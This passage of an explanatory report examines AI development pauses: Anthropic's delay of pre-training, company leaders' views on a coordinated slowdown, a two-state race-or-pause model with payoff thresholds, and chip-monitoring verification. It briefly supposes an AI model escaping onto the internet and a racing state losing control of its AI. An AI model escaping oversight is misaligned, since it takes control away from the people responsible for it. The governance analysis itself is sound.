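Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pre-training its next model. The company wanted stronger security and better alignment first. Amodei wrote that no safety incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News reports that the company is moving more than 100 further employees to security and alignment work, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to develop more capable ones. Diario TI describes these steps as experiments that Anthropic could drop.

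Both companies justified these decisions by citing incidents, capability levels and the state of their safeguards, without giving a probability of catastrophe. Their staff may have had one in mind, but the stated reasons would have been good enough without it. For example, an engineer who thinks AI will never threaten humanity still has reason to stop a model that escapes onto the internet.

Amodei rejects deciding by a probability of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it fundamentally wrong to treat AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. He believes the right choices could make it very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe AI could not be built safely. A probability that depends on choices can still guide a decision, since the break-even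 formula compares the risk with and without a halt. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Anyone who holds that estimate and still opposes a halt must think a halt would remove little of the risk or sacrifice a great deal. Amodei does think so, calling a halt infeasible and undesirable because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

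Events in 2026 give some support to triggers, because visible failures led companies to stop, which years of argument about p(doom) had not done. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long or costly halt, because each company decided for itself when its trigger had gone off and when to resume, and the known halts lasted weeks. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones entirely. Neither company had gone that far by early December.

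### Proposals for a coordinated slowdown

A company that stops alone may lose its lead, which is why several company heads want everyone to slow down together. Amodei's September plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, democratic governments and industry would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting.

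*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported a slowdown, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted companies to ensure safety themselves, and argued that legal liability already gives them reason to. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that market forces were enough. Companies whose leaders trust different experts will not all join a voluntary halt, and a company that stays out can undo much of the halt's effect.

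*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists further obstacles, including competition with China, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. The pursuit of profit has since become a larger obstacle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News, and it now has public shareholders who could lose money in a long halt.

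On 30 November Amodei proposed that the government be able to block training, and called legislation the only way to ensure that everyone complies. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Companies would prove their safeguards before each new limit. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb compliance costs that small ones can't. Axios reports that, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

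### When rival states trust different experts

States have the same problem, without a common government to bind them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states competing to build superintelligence, each of which chooses to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win, and because it takes full precautions, its AI is certain to be safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI and both states suffer a catastrophe.

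A safe win is worth 1. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, running from 0 (both benefit equally) to 1 (the winner takes everything). A catastrophe costs both states K, measured against the value of a safe win. If q is the risk from racing and B is the speed a state gains by racing, a state does better to pause alongside a pausing rival when

K > (W / q) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

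In the paper's first example, W is 1 and B is 1.5, which gives a racing state an 82% chance of beating an equally advanced rival that pauses. With these values, two equal states both race if loss of control is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those thresholds, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. When one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the state behind races to catch up.

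The thresholds fall when winning matters less or when the outcome of the race is harder to predict. They depend heavily on the 15%, which Roussel and colleagues chose after reviewing surveys of AI researchers. None of the surveys they cite gives that figure. The median estimate in 2023 was 5%, and an older survey put the combined risk of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%. Roussel and colleagues also cite the share of researchers who gave at least 10%, which is a proportion of people rather than a probability of catastrophe. The surveys also measured how likely researchers think AI is to end badly, whereas the model needs the extra risk created by racing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty in the survey evidence. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

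The paper assumes that both states face the same cost of losing control, and leaves differing beliefs to future work. Its formula can be extended to a state that believes the risk is lower. In the paper, a state gains speed in proportion to the safety it gives up, so setting q to 1% would also shrink B and raise the first threshold only to 3.8. But a state that merely believes racing is safer still gains the same speed, so the table keeps B at 1.5.

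| Risk of racing, as the state sees it | K needed to pause if the rival pauses | K needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 1% | 38 | 171 |
| 0.1% | 387 | 1,738 |

Suppose one state puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and the other at 1%, and both think loss of control would be ten times as bad as a safe victory is good. The first state pauses whatever its rival does, and the second races. By the first state's own estimate, its pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to 12%, because its rival then usually wins.

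If both states think loss of control would be 100 times as bad, the first still pauses in every case. The second knows this and pauses too, because 100 is above its threshold of 38. The two states can therefore halt together even though their estimates differ by a factor of 15, but a state with an estimate of 0.1% would still race.

Sharing the benefits can also make up for a difference in beliefs. With K at ten, the state that estimates the risk at 1% would join the pause if W fell below about 0.28, meaning that the loser of a safe race would get at least 72% of the winner's gain. Negotiators may find a promise to share easier to discuss than the probability of extinction, although the losing state would have to trust the winner to keep it.

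Each state would also need to check that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that finds and monitors the specialised chips used for AI. The coalition would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States halted, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

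Their agreement would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. A government that believed the risk was 1% would probably want a higher limit, so the two sides could agree to halt but disagree about where to set it.
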